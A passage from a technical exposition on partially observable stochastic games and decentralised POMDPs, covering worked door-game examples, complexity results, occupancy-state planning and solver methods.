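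Suppose the guard enters round two believing with probability $q \ge 1/2$ that the door the intruder used is the better one, and watches that door with probability $g$. For $g$ between 1/3 and 2/3, the intruder prefers its better door in both states. It earns $2(1-g)$ if that is the door it used before and $2g$ if it is the other one. The average is

$$2q(1-g) + 2(1-q)g = 2q + (2 - 4q)g,$$

which does not increase with $g$, so the guard can raise $g$ to 2/3. Beyond 2/3, an intruder whose better door is the one it used before would switch to the other door, and its average gain would rise again. Below 1/3, the guard also does no better than at 2/3. Substituting $g = 2/3$ gives the value of round two:

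$$\frac{4 - 2q}{3}.$$

It is 1 when the guard knows nothing ($q = 1/2$) and falls to 2/3 when the guard is certain ($q = 1$).

The guard's belief depends on how the intruder played in round one. If the intruder takes the better door with probability $z \ge 1/2$, Bayes' rule gives $q = z$. The intruder's door is then worth $2z + (1-z) = 1 + z$ on average, and the guard watches it half the time, so the total over both rounds is

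$$\frac{1+z}{2} + \frac{4-2z}{3} = \frac{11 - z}{6}.$$

An intruder who always takes the better door in round one secures $1 + 2/3 = 5/3$. Choosing at random in round one and using the secret only in round two secures $3/4 + 1 = 7/4$, because concealing the secret loses 1/4 in round one but gains 1/3 in round two. Favouring the worse door in round one lowers the total, since it also reveals the secret.

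The guard can hold the intruder to 7/4 by choosing a door with a coin toss in round one and then, with probability 5/8, watching the door that the intruder used. An intruder who starts with the better door earns at most $1 + 2 \times 3/8$, and one who starts with the worse door earns at most $1/2 + 2 \times 5/8$. Both equal 7/4, so that is the value of the game.

The guard cannot find 5/8 from its belief alone. Against an intruder who chooses at random in round one, the guard's belief is 1/2, and round two is worth 1 for every $g$ between 1/3 and 2/3. But if the guard used $g = 1/2$, the intruder could take the better door in both rounds and earn 2 in total. Solving the last round first therefore gives the right value here but not the right policy, because the guard's choice in round two also has to discourage the intruder from deviating in round one.

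The example also shows why a POSG, unlike a zero-sum Markov game, cannot have one value for each state. At the start of round two, the state "left is better" is worth 2/3 to the intruder if the guard knows that the left door is better. If the guard wrongly believes that the right door is better, it watches that door two thirds of the time, and the same state is worth 4/3 to the intruder.

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler analysed long games of this kind in the 1960s. When one player has a permanent secret, the long-run average reward depends on how much of the secret that player reveals. Here revealing any of it lowers the intruder's average reward, so the intruder does best to reveal nothing. The average then approaches 3/4 per round, the same as if neither player knew the secret.

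### Beliefs that depend on policies

In a POMDP, the belief update needs only $T$, $Z$ and the agent's own history. The guard needs more. Let $a$ be the probability that the intruder goes left when the left door is better, and $b$ the probability that it goes left when the right door is better. After seeing the intruder go left, the guard should believe that the left door is better with probability

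$$q = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ are part of the intruder's policy, so nobody can compute the guard's belief from the rules of the game alone. Becker and Sunberg (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods*, describe this as the main obstacle to using POMDP methods in games. A planner needs the policies to compute the beliefs, but it is still trying to find those policies.

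In the door game, the intruder knows what the guard has seen, so it can work out the guard's belief. If the guard instead relies on a blurry camera whose pictures the intruder never sees, the intruder needs a probability distribution over the guard's possible beliefs. To predict the intruder, the guard then needs beliefs about that distribution, and this nesting has no natural end.

The difficulty disappears if all players but one commit to known policies. *Partially Observed, Multi-objective Markov Games* (Chang, Erera and White, 2014) studies a leader who commits to a policy with limited memory and a follower who knows that policy. The follower faces a POMDP, with a belief over the state and the leader's recent private observations. In the paper's application, the leader runs a factory that processes liquid eggs and the follower wants to contaminate them. Giving the attacker knowledge of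 the factory's policy is a pessimistic assumption, which suits a safety analysis. But solving the follower's POMDP only gives a best response to one factory policy, so the factory still has to search for a good policy.

Another approach, the interactive POMDP, adds models of the other agents to the state. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, point out that an opponent has doubly exponentially many policies, so covering them all takes as many states. Becker and Sunberg add that these methods cannot find equilibria that require randomising, because every POMDP has a deterministic optimal policy. Every equilibrium of the door game requires randomising.

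### Dynamic programming over policy trees

*Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) introduced the first exact dynamic programming algorithm for POSGs. It extends a POMDP method that gives each policy tree a vector of its expected rewards from each state. The value of a tree at a belief is the average of these rewards, weighted by the belief. A planner can discard a tree if the other trees include a best choice at every belief.

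In the version for games, player $i$'s belief is a probability distribution over pairs consisting of a state and the policy trees that the other players will follow from then on. A value vector has one entry for every such pair. The planner thus does not need to know the other players' policies, because they are among the things player $i$ is uncertain about. The algorithm starts with trees of a single action and repeats the following steps until the trees are as deep as the horizon:

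1. For each player, build every tree that is one round deeper, by choosing a root action and attaching one of the existing trees to each observation.
2. Compute the value vectors of the new trees.
3. Remove a tree if, at every belief, some other tree of the same player does at least as well. Go around the players until nobody can remove any more trees. One player's removals leave the others with less to be uncertain about, which may make more of their trees removable.

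In the last round of the door game with a secret, the guard doesn't know which door is better or where the intruder will go, so there are four possible pairs. Watching left is best if the intruder goes left, and watching right is best otherwise, so both trees stay.

Bernstein and colleagues proved that their algorithm performs iterated elimination of very weakly dominated strategies without writing down the payoff table, which would need a row or column for every complete policy tree. A strategy is very weakly dominated if some mixture of the player's other strategies does at least as well whatever the other players do. In games with shared rewards, at least one optimal joint policy remains after elimination. In two-player zero-sum games, the value of the game also stays the same, because a player can replace any eliminated strategy with the mixture that dominates it.

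With mixed rewards the result is weaker. The algorithm returns a set of trees for each player, the players still have to choose among them, and the eliminations may have removed some equilibria. Bernstein and colleagues considered a stricter test that removes only trees that are worse at every belief, but it can discard sensible policies too early. Such a policy may contain a branch that is strictly worse than its alternatives but is never reached in play, and the test would discard that branch and every policy that contains it.

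Bernstein and colleagues tested the algorithm on a problem in which two radio nodes share a channel. If both transmit at once, their messages collide, and each node keeps its message for the next round. Each node has two actions and two observations, and the game has five states. On a machine with two gigabytes of memory, building every tree without pruning reached three rounds. At four rounds, a full set of value vectors for one player would have $5 \times 32{,}768^2$ entries, more than five billion. With pruning, the algorithm reached four rounds, only one more, and kept about 1 per cent of the policies that the unpruned method would have produced.

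### What competition adds to the cost

With an infinite horizon, whether a player can reach a given expected reward is undecidable for POSGs, since it is already undecidable for POMDPs. With a finite horizon, the team version with shared rewards is NEXP-complete. *Competition adds complexity* (Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2007) studies the case where a second team opposes the first. Each team has $k$ players, and the game lasts as many rounds as its description has bits. The problem is to decide whether the first team has deterministic policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward whatever the second team does. For every $k \ge 2$, this problem is complete for NEXP$^{\text{NP}}$, the class of problems that a NEXP computation can solve with an oracle that answers any question in NP in one step.

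The problem is easier when all agents cooperate, because solutions are easier to check. A policy must name an action for each of exponentially many histories, so writing down a team's policies takes exponential space. An algorithm can then calculate their expected reward in exponential time. If there are opponents, the policies must succeed against every reply, and each reply is exponentially long too. Goldsmith and Mundhenk's algorithm therefore writes down the first team's policies and builds them into a new, exponentially large game in which each state records the whole history. It then queries the oracle to determine whether the second team has a reply that defeats those policies.

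Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that no easier class suffices by using a puzzle about tiling a square with $2^m$ cells on each side, where rules specify which tiles may be neighbours. The puzzle asks whether the square has a tiling whose last row cannot be the first row of a second tiled square. In the game, the first team must know a tiling of the first square, and the second team tries to extend it to the second.

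To test a team, the game gives each of two teammates a cell to fill with a tile, without telling either which cell the other has. If they have the same cell, they must choose the same tile. If their cells are neighbours, the tiles must fit together. The penalty for a failed test exceeds the number of possible runs of the game, so a single failure outweighs all the successes combined. Another test compares the first team's last row with the second team's first row.

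The teammates check each other's answers, so the proof needs at least two players per team. Goldsmith and Mundhenk left the case of one player on each side open. If rewards are opposed and both players may randomise, that case can be solved in exponential time, because the game tree has exponentially many nodes and a linear program that Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel introduced in 1994 finds the value in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Allen proves NEXP$^{\text{NP}}$-completeness for two teams of any size under one definition of rational competition in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, so the complexity for small teams depends on the definition used.

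Much of this complexity comes from letting players remember past observations. If every player must choose its action from its latest observation alone, a policy is short enough to write down and check quickly. Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that the cooperative problem is then NP-complete, as it is for a single player.

### One-sided information

These results describe the worst case, and some restrictions on what the players observe make POSGs easier. In a two-player one-sided POSG, one player sees everything. In the definition given by *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025), that player's policy may depend on all past states, actions and observations, while the other player's policy depends on its own actions and observations. The informed player therefore always knows what the other has seen, so the nesting of beliefs stops.

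If the rewards are opposed, the value is a function of the uninformed player's belief $b$. With $t$ rounds left and an informed player who maximises, it satisfies

$$V_t(b) = \max_x \min_y \Bigl[ r(b, x, y) + \sum_o P(o \mid b, x, y)\, V_{t-1}(b_{x,o}) \Bigr].$$

Here $x$ gives the informed player's probabilities for its actions in each state, $y$ gives the uninformed player's action probabilities, and $r$ is the expected reward. The sum runs over everything the uninformed player might learn in this round, including its own action, and $b_{x,o}$ is its new belief. Computing that belief requires only $x$, which the current round's maximisation chooses, so the recursion is not circular. The calculation for the two-round door game used this recursion, with the maximum at $z = 1/2$.

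In 2017, Karel Horák, Branislav Bošanský and Michal Pěchouček adapted heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), an algorithm for POMDPs, to one-sided POSGs. HSVI keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value function and improves them at the beliefs that matter most. *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to games in which both players have private information. The leading methods for these games had been linear programming and regret minimisation.

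The extension replaces the belief with an occupancy state, a probability distribution over the hidden state and both players' histories. This is the distribution an outsider would expect if they knew both policies so far. In the door game, $a$ and $b$ determine the occupancy state after round one, and round two then has value $1 - |a - b|/3$. Although there are infinitely many occupancy states, the algorithm comes within any chosen error of the game's value in finite time. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) and *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) address the same class of games.

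### Observations that reveal the state

Sometimes the players do not know the rules and have to learn an equilibrium by playing. Liu and colleagues identify a condition under which they can do this in a reasonable number of games. The condition concerns the matrix of observation probabilities, which has one row for each joint observation and one column for each state. The game is $\alpha$-weakly revealing if, in every round, the smallest singular value of this matrix is at least $\alpha > 0$. Two different probability distributions over states then never produce the same distribution of joint observations. For two states and one sensor that is right 85 per cent of the time, the matrix has 0.85 on the diagonal and 0.15 elsewhere, and its smallest singular value is 0.7. If the sensor is right only half the time, the smallest singular value is 0 and the condition fails.

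The condition concerns the observations of all players together. The door game with a secret satisfies it with $\alpha = 1$, the highest possible value, because the intruder's observation identifies the state, even though the guard learns nothing from its own observation.

The learning algorithm keeps every set of rules that explains the data almost as well as the best-fitting one. For each player and each joint policy, it finds the highest value the player could get under any of these sets and enters it in a payoff table. It then computes an equilibrium of the table. The players follow this equilibrium for one game, and the algorithm adds what they all saw to the data. The number of games it needs is polynomial in the horizon, $1/\alpha$, the desired accuracy and the numbers of states, joint actions and joint observations. The amount of computation is far larger, because the table has an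 entry for every combination of policy trees.

The players learn together here, so the algorithm has access to all their observations. Liu and colleagues show that learning against a real opponent can fail if the learner sees only its own side. In some zero-sum games with $\alpha = 1$, the learner does worse by a constant amount per game than it could guarantee if it knew the rules, until it has played exponentially many games. This happens even if the opponent always uses the same deterministic policy and the learner knows it. If the players can watch replays that show both sides after each game, as they can in StarCraft and Dota, the average shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ games.

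### Sharing information with a delay

Players who share some of what they see can avoid the circular beliefs. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, divide each player's information into a common part $c$, which everyone has, and a private part $p_i$. They build on Ashutosh Nayyar and colleagues' observation that a solver can work backwards from the last round if the probabilities $P(s, p \mid c)$ of the state and the private parts do not depend on past policies. For each possible $c$, every player then chooses a prescription, a rule that names an action for each $p_i$ it might hold. In the door game, the intruder's deterministic prescriptions are the four ways of assigning a door to each of the two states.

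One-step delayed sharing satisfies the condition. All players reveal their observations and actions one round late, so only each player's newest observation is private. The common part then contains every past joint action and observation, so Bayes' rule can be applied without knowing the players' policies. Liu and Zhang list other cases, including a game in which one player controls the state and learns the other's observations after a fixed delay, as happens in network routing.

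The two-round door game violates the condition because the intruder never has to reveal the secret. If the rules force the intruder to reveal it after round one, the guard's belief no longer depends on how the intruder played. The intruder then gains nothing by hiding the secret in round one, so it takes the better door immediately and earns $1 + 2/3 = 5/3$ in total instead of 7/4. The new game is easier to solve because the intruder cannot conceal the secret after round one. A model with delayed sharing is therefore appropriate only if the players actually share their information.

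Sharing does not stop the histories from growing. If no player forgets anything, the number of possible common parts times the number of possible joint private parts in round $h$ is at least $(|O||A|)^{h-1}$, where $O$ and $A$ are the sets of joint observations and joint actions. For two players with two actions and two observations each, that is $16^9$, or about 69 billion, in round ten. Liu and Zhang therefore keep only a recent window of the common information. This is safe if the joint observations are informative enough, meaning that for some constant $\kappa > 0$ any two beliefs that differ by a total of $d$ lead to observation probabilities that differ by at least $\kappa d$. The 85 per cent sensor has $\kappa = 0.7$. Old information then affects the current belief less and less, and Liu and Zhang's algorithm finds approximate equilibria in quasi-polynomial time for several standard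 kinds of sharing.

Neither condition is enough on its own. If the players share everything but their observations reveal little about the state, the problem includes POMDPs, which are PSPACE-hard. If the joint observations reveal the state but the players share nothing, the problem is still hard. Adding a player who sees the state but whose actions have no effect to any hard POMDP makes the joint observations fully informative, but the original player's problem is as hard as before. Liu and Zhang prove that finding even an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium is PSPACE-hard in both cases.

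The running times in that work still grow exponentially with the number of players. Jordan and Kamgarpour avoid this growth in potential games where each player's part of the state and its observations depend only on its own actions, so a player can form a belief about its part from its own history alone. They also assume filter stability, which means that each new action and observation reduces the difference between any two beliefs by at least a fixed proportion. If that proportion is 30 per cent, less than 3 per cent of the difference remains after ten rounds. Under these assumptions, players can base their decisions on a short window of recent history, learn without communicating, and reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time.

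### Particles instead of exact beliefs

When the state includes positions or speeds, computing a belief exactly may be impossible. POMDP planners often represent a belief by a set of weighted sample states, called particles. Becker and Sunberg adapted this technique to POSGs by storing particles for joint histories instead of for each player's own history. A joint history records what all players did and saw, so Bayes' rule gives the distribution over states without the players' policies.

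The algorithm builds a tree with a node for every joint history it samples and a set of particles at each node. Nodes that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the algorithm assigns probabilities to the nodes in a set only once it has candidate policies for all players. It then improves all the policies together by counterfactual regret minimisation, which shifts probability towards actions that would have given higher payoffs in earlier iterations.

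Becker and Sunberg prove that an equilibrium of the particle tree is close to an equilibrium of the real game. Let $\delta_i$ be the most that player $i$ could gain by deviating in the real game and $\hat\delta_i$ the same gain in the particle tree. If the particles misjudge the value of each joint policy by at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\sum_i \delta_i \le \sum_i \bigl(\hat\delta_i + 2\varepsilon\bigr).$$

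The factor of 2 accounts for errors in the particle estimates of both the current policy and the best deviation from it. With enough particles, the error is small with high probability. The bound does not include the number of states, so it also applies to continuous state spaces.

The bounds are much too loose to guarantee anything at a practical scale, as Becker and Sunberg acknowledge. For two-player zero-sum games, the error after $K$ iterations includes the factor $(|A_i|^3 C)^{(D+1)/2}/\sqrt{K}$, where $C$ is the number of particles and $D$ the horizon. With six actions, 100 particles and $D = 5$, this factor falls below 1 only after about $10^{26}$ iterations. The proof also seems to undercount, because the error bound must hold for every deterministic joint policy but the formula counts joint histories. With two players, two actions and two observations each, and four rounds, there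 are 4,369 such histories but about a billion joint policies. Correcting the count would require more particles, but the bound would still not depend on the number of states.

The practical evidence comes from a game of tag on a plane. A pursuer and an evader each move in one of six directions and observe only which quadrant the other is in, and the pursuer scores by coming within a distance of 0.1. Becker and Sunberg solved the game for five time steps with 100 particles per belief and 1,000 iterations, and repeated this 100 times. The resulting policies were highly random, unlike those a POMDP planner would produce. To estimate how much an opponent could gain against these policies, they used a POMDP planner to search for a best response. The planner can miss the best response, so the estimates may be too low.

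## Shared rewards with private observations

In the door game with a secret, the intruder gains by hiding what it knows. Teammates with a common reward have no reason to hide information from each other, but their problem is still extremely hard in the worst case, because agents that cannot communicate must act on different information.

### Dec-POMDPs and Dec-MDPs

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is a POSG with one reward function $R$ for all agents. Most work on the model assumes a finite horizon $H$ and no discounting, which gives the tuple

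$$(N, S, \{A_i\}_{i \in N}, T, R, \{O_i\}_{i \in N}, Z, H, b_0).$$

Before play starts, a designer who knows the rules chooses a joint policy to maximize expected total reward. During play, each agent acts only on its own observations.

A decentralised Markov decision process (Dec-MDP) is a Dec-POMDP in which the agents' observations together always determine the state. Formally, there is a function $J$ with $J(o_1, \dots, o_n) = s'$ whenever $Z(o \mid s', a) > 0$. Each agent may still see only part of the state, unlike in the fully observed teams discussed earlier.

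Randomising does not help a team, for the same reason that it does not help a single agent. Replacing each agent's mixture of policies with the best policy in it, one agent at a time, gives a deterministic joint policy that is no worse. Under a deterministic policy, an agent's observations determine its past actions, so the policy only has to assign an action to each sequence of observations.

With two actions and two observations, each agent has 128 policies at horizon 3 and 32,768 at horizon 4. Two agents therefore have $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, joint policies at horizon 4. A computer that evaluates a billion joint policies per second would need about a second to evaluate all of them at horizon 4 and about 146 years at horizon 5.

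### Two robots and two doors

Suppose two robots must each enter one of two doors, and a fair coin toss determines which door is correct. Both receive a reward of 1 if both enter the correct door, and 0 otherwise. Each robot privately receives a signal that names the correct door with probability 0.8, and the signals err independently. The probabilities of all the combinations are as follows.

| Signals (robot 1, robot 2) | Left door is correct | Right door is correct |
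|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| left, right | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| right, left | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| right, right | 0.02 | 0.32 |

If both robots follow their own signals, they succeed with probability $0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64$. If they ignore the signals and agree in advance to go left, they succeed with probability 0.50. If one follows its signal and the other always goes left, they succeed only when the left door is correct and the signal is correct, with probability 0.40. Each robot has four possible rules, and 0.64 is the highest success probability among the 16 combinations.

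If the robots could pool their signals, they could choose the more likely door in every row and succeed with probability $0.32 + 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.32 = 0.80$. The gain of 0.16 comes entirely from the two rows in which the signals disagree. In those rows, robots that pool their signals enter the same door and are right half of the time, while robots that follow their own signals enter different doors and always fail. They cannot fix this without pooling, because robot 1 has to respond to the signal "left" in the same way whatever robot 2 has seen.

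The value of communication is the difference between the best result with free communication and the best result without it. Here it is 0.16, and one message is enough to obtain it. If Robot 1 announces its signal and both robots follow it, they also succeed with probability 0.80.

If each signal is correct with probability $r \ge 1/2$, two robots succeed with probability $r^2$ by following their own signals, $1/2$ by ignoring them and $r$ by pooling them. Robots that cannot communicate should therefore ignore their signals when $r$ is below about 0.707, even though the signals contain useful information. Following separate signals works even less well with more robots. Four robots with 80 per cent signals all succeed with probability 0.41 if each follows its own, compared with 0.50 if they ignore them and 0.896 if they pool them.

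Always going left is also a Nash equilibrium, since the team's chance falls to 0.40 if only one robot switches to following its signal. Algorithms that improve one agent's policy at a time can therefore stop at 0.50. One example is JESP, which Ranjit Nair and colleagues introduced in 2003.

Now suppose each robot receives two independent signals before it chooses. The second signal would not improve a lone robot's 0.8 chance of finding the correct door, but it helps the team. If each robot goes left unless both of its signals indicate the right-hand door, it finds the correct door with probability 0.96 when that door is on the left and 0.64 when it is on the right. The team then succeeds with probability $(0.96^2 + 0.64^2)/2 \approx 0.666$, which is more than 0.64.

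A robot that has received one signal of each kind believes that the doors are equally likely to be correct, as it would with no signals. It still does better to go left, because its teammate is more likely to find the correct door when that door is the left one. A belief about the state therefore does not determine the best action here, as it would in a POMDP.

The problem also remains in a Dec-MDP, where the robots' observations together reveal the state. Suppose there are two lights, each independently red or green with equal probability, and each robot sees one of them. The left door is correct if the colours match, and the right door if they differ. Robots that can talk always succeed. Without communication they succeed at most half of the time, because whichever door a robot picks is correct for only one of the other light's two possible colours.

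### Why the general problem is so hard

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) proves that deciding whether some joint policy has at least a given expected reward is NEXP-complete. The result holds for both Dec-POMDPs and Dec-MDPs with any fixed number of agents, two or more, provided that the horizon is smaller than the number of states. This limit ensures that an algorithm can write down and check a joint policy in exponential time, and without it both problems remain NEXP-hard. Neither problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. If NEXP contains problems that cannot be solved in exponential time, as most complexity theorists believe, then neither has an exponential-time algorithm.

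The hardness proof uses a simpler version of the tiling puzzle from the previous section. The question is only whether tiles can fill an $n \times n$ board so that all horizontal and vertical neighbours are permitted pairs and a specified tile lies in the corner. The problem is NEXP-complete because the input gives $n$ in binary. Writing $n = 1{,}024$ takes eleven binary digits, but a board of that size has more than a million cells.

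In a conference version of the paper from 2000, posted online in 2013, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman gave a simpler reduction for Dec-POMDPs. The game works as follows:

1. For $4 \log_2 n$ rounds, coin tosses choose the coordinates of two cells, one bit at a time. Agent 1 sees only the bits of the first cell and agent 2 only those of the second.
2. Each agent names a tile type for its cell.
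3. The reward is $-1$ if the answers break a rule and 0 otherwise. Two agents with the same cell must name the same tile, agents with neighbouring cells must name a permitted pair, and an agent with the corner cell must name the specified tile.

With $n = 1{,}024$, the coin tosses take 40 rounds. An agent's policy names a tile for each of the million cells it might receive, so the policy is a complete tiling of the board. Agent 1 cannot tell whether agent 2 has the same cell, a neighbouring cell or a distant one, so it cannot adapt its answer to the test. The tests with equal cells require the two agents to use the same tiling, and the other tests require that tiling to obey the rules. Every pair of cells comes up with positive probability, so the highest expected reward is 0 if a valid tiling exists and negative otherwise.

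The game needs few states because its state does not record the cells. Two numbers can be checked for a difference of 1 by comparing their bits in pairs, starting from the lowest. Adding 1 turns any 1s at the end into 0s and the next 0 into a 1, and leaves the other bits unchanged. For example, 5 is 0101 and 6 is 0110, so the pairs are (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (0,0). The state therefore only has to record a counter and which part of this pattern the comparison has reached.

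A row of three cells shows why the agents must be separate. Suppose there are two tile types, A and B, the left corner must hold A, and the only permitted horizontal pair is A followed by B. No valid tiling exists, because the middle cell would have to be B to follow the left cell and A to precede the right one. An agent that saw both cells could still pass every test by answering A for the left cell and B for the right cell of any neighbouring pair, but two agents that each see only one cell fail at least one of the nine possible tests.

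The same reduction does not work for a two-agent Dec-MDP, because it hides the relation between the cells from both agents, which a Dec-MDP does not allow. In the 2002 proof, the agents therefore name their tiles first and then repeat their cells' coordinates bit by bit, and the game computes the relation from what they repeat. To prevent them from lying, the game stores one randomly chosen bit of each agent's cell and shows it only to the other agent. Because an agent does not know which of its bits the game will check, it has to repeat all of them correctly.

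Interactive proofs, in which a computationally limited verifier questions provers it does not trust, follow the same pattern. With one prover, the verifier can check exactly the problems in PSPACE. With two provers that cannot talk to each other, it can check everything in NEXP, as László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved around 1990. The verifier gains this power by comparing the provers' answers, as a detective does after questioning suspects in separate rooms.

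The corresponding single-agent problem, the finite-horizon POMDP, is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can work through the tree of possible observations one branch at a time, choosing the best action at each history and keeping only the resulting value, so it never has to store the whole policy. In a Dec-POMDP, the best action at one agent's history depends on the actions its teammates take at all the histories they might have at that point. Those actions must also suit the agent's other possible histories, so the branches can't be solved separately.

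Zinovi Rabinovich and colleagues showed in 2003 that finding an approximately optimal joint policy is also NEXP-hard. The infinite-horizon problem is undecidable for Dec-MDPs, as it is for POMDPs.

### Free and costly communication

In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, first published in 2002, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) added messages to the model and classified the resulting problems. All entries below assume a finite horizon.

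| What the agents observe | No communication | Free communication |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Their observations together leave the state uncertain | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |

If messages are free, instantaneous and reliable, it is optimal for the agents to share every observation, because an agent that has all the observations can work out which messages its teammates would have sent under any other communication policy and act as it would have acted on them. The team then becomes a single agent that receives the joint observation and chooses the joint action, so its problem is a POMDP, or an MDP if the joint observation reveals the state.

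If sending a message reduces the team's reward, the general problem remains NEXP-complete, because the agents must also decide when a message is worth sending. In the robot example, robot 1 should announce its signal only if doing so reduces the reward by less than 0.16. Rules that ignore this calculation can lead agents to send unnecessary messages. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM, a system for coordinating teams of agents, does this in a wide range of situations.

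Agents can also communicate without sending messages. If robot 2 can watch which door robot 1 enters and then follow it, the team succeeds with probability 0.80. Goldman and Zilberstein (*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, 2011, first published in 2004) call this indirect communication. A Dec-POMDP can already represent it because one agent's action can affect another's observation. A solver therefore has to work out any such signaling as part of the joint policy.

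### Agents that cannot affect each other

The problem becomes easier if no agent can affect what the others observe or the states they are in. Suppose the state consists of one part per agent, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, and

$$T(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{i} T_i(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i),$$

and that each agent's observation depends only on its own part of the state and its own action. Goldman and Zilberstein proved that a Dec-MDP with these independent transitions and observations is NP-complete for a finite horizon.

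In such a problem, each agent always knows its own part of the state, and its past observations reveal nothing more about the others. An optimal policy therefore needs only the agent's current part $s_i$ and the round number. With ten possible values of $s_i$ and a horizon of 20, that is a table of 200 entries, whereas a general policy with ten observations has more than $10^{19}$. An algorithm can check a proposed set of tables in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. It is still NP-hard because choosing the best combination of tables is hard even when each agent acts only once.

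Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004), in *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, use Mars rovers as an example. The rovers work in separate areas and cannot talk to each other, but a few sites lie on the border between areas, and a second photograph of the same site adds little. If the reward were simply the sum of what each rover collected, each rover could solve its own MDP. With two rovers and shared tasks, the expected total is

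$$V = V_1 + V_2 + \sum_k c_k\, p_{1k}\, p_{2k},$$

where $V_i$ is rover $i$'s expected reward counted separately, $p_{ik}$ is the probability that rover $i$ completes task $k$, and $c_k$ is the correction if both complete it. The probabilities multiply because the rovers are independent.

Suppose a photograph is worth 10 but a second copy adds only 2, so $c = -8$. If rover 2 takes the photograph with probability 0.75, the photograph is worth $10 - 8 \times 0.75 = 4$ to rover 1. Rover 1 should skip the site if it can earn more than 4 elsewhere in the same time. Rover 2's policy affects rover 1's choice only through the probabilities $p_{2k}$. Becker and colleagues' algorithm finds a set of policies for rover 1 that contains an optimal one for every combination of these probabilities, then looks for rover 2's best policy to pair with each one.

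A shared goal can make such problems easier still. If two robots only have to reach one fixed meeting point, every move carries the same penalty, and neither affects the other's movement, then each can take its own quickest route and the problem is in P. Goldman and Zilberstein extend this to several meeting points, provided that a robot never benefits from changing its destination on the way.

Independence is a strong assumption that excludes two robots carrying a chair together (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2008, *Exploiting Locality of Interaction in Factored Dec-POMDPs*). Goldman and Zilberstein also required the agents' combined observations to reveal the state, and left open whether independence alone lowers the complexity of a Dec-POMDP below NEXP.

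### Planning over occupancy states

Jilles Dibangoye and colleagues showed in 2016 that a general Dec-POMDP can be converted into a single-agent problem without restricting what the agents observe. The single agent is a planner who works before play begins and sees no observations at all. In round $t$ it chooses a joint decision rule $\delta$, which assigns each agent an action for every history the agent might have. The planner's state is the occupancy state from the previous section, where $\xi_t(s, h)$ is the probability of state $s$ and joint history $h$. With $a = \delta(h)$, the next occupancy state is

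$$\xi_{t+1}(s', (h, a, o)) = Z(o \mid s', a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, \xi_t(s, h).$$

Chance has no effect on this update, because the planner keeps the whole distribution instead of waiting to see which outcome occurs. The problem is therefore a deterministic MDP, and its value function satisfies

$$V_t(\xi_t) = \max_{\delta} \Bigl[\sum_{s, h} \xi_t(s, h)\, R(s, \delta(h)) + V_{t+1}(\xi_{t+1})\Bigr],$$

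where $R(s, a)$ is the expected reward for joint action $a$ in state $s$. A policy that is optimal for the planner is optimal for the team.

The table of signals and doors in the robot example is an occupancy state. The planner compares the 16 joint decision rules, and the best one achieves 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64. No rule can achieve 0.80, because each robot can react only to its own signal.

The expected reward of any fixed plan for the remaining rounds is linear in $\xi$, so $V_t$ is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. A solver can therefore use a good plan for one occupancy state to bound the value of others, much as POMDP solvers do with beliefs.

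The reduction does not shorten the description. With two agents and two observations each, there are $2^{20}$ joint observation sequences after ten rounds, and the occupancy state may need an entry for each combination of sequence and state. The number of joint decision rules grows even faster: with two actions per agent, it is 65,536 after three rounds and more than four billion after four. The planner must also know $T$ and $Z$ to compute the updates, so Garrido-Merchán classes the method as a planning tool that works for learning only under further assumptions.

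Occupancy states become smaller when the problem has more structure. According to *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024), they shrink to a single state when all players see everything, and to a belief when actions and observations are public. For Dec-MDPs with independent transitions and observations, *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) drops the histories and plans over distributions of states alone. *Decentralized Transmission Policies for Energy Harvesting Devices* (2016) uses a similar reduction for wireless devices that collect their own energy, where the planner's state is a distribution over battery levels.

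### What solvers can handle

Exact solvers rely on discarding most joint policies without evaluating them. Multi-agent A*, which Daniel Szer and colleagues introduced in 2005, builds a joint policy round by round. It adds each unfinished policy's expected reward so far to an upper bound on the reward from the remaining rounds, and drops the policy if the total is lower than the reward of a complete policy already found. A natural upper bound is the value with free communication, which is much easier to compute than the true optimum. In the robot example, this bound is 0.80 and the true optimum is 0.64.

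The standard test is the decentralised tiger problem, in which two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. Each agent has three actions and two observations. By 2013, refined versions of this search had solved it exactly for six rounds, where there are more than $10^{60}$ joint policies. The unpruned enumeration from the previous section could solve only up to three rounds on a problem of similar size.

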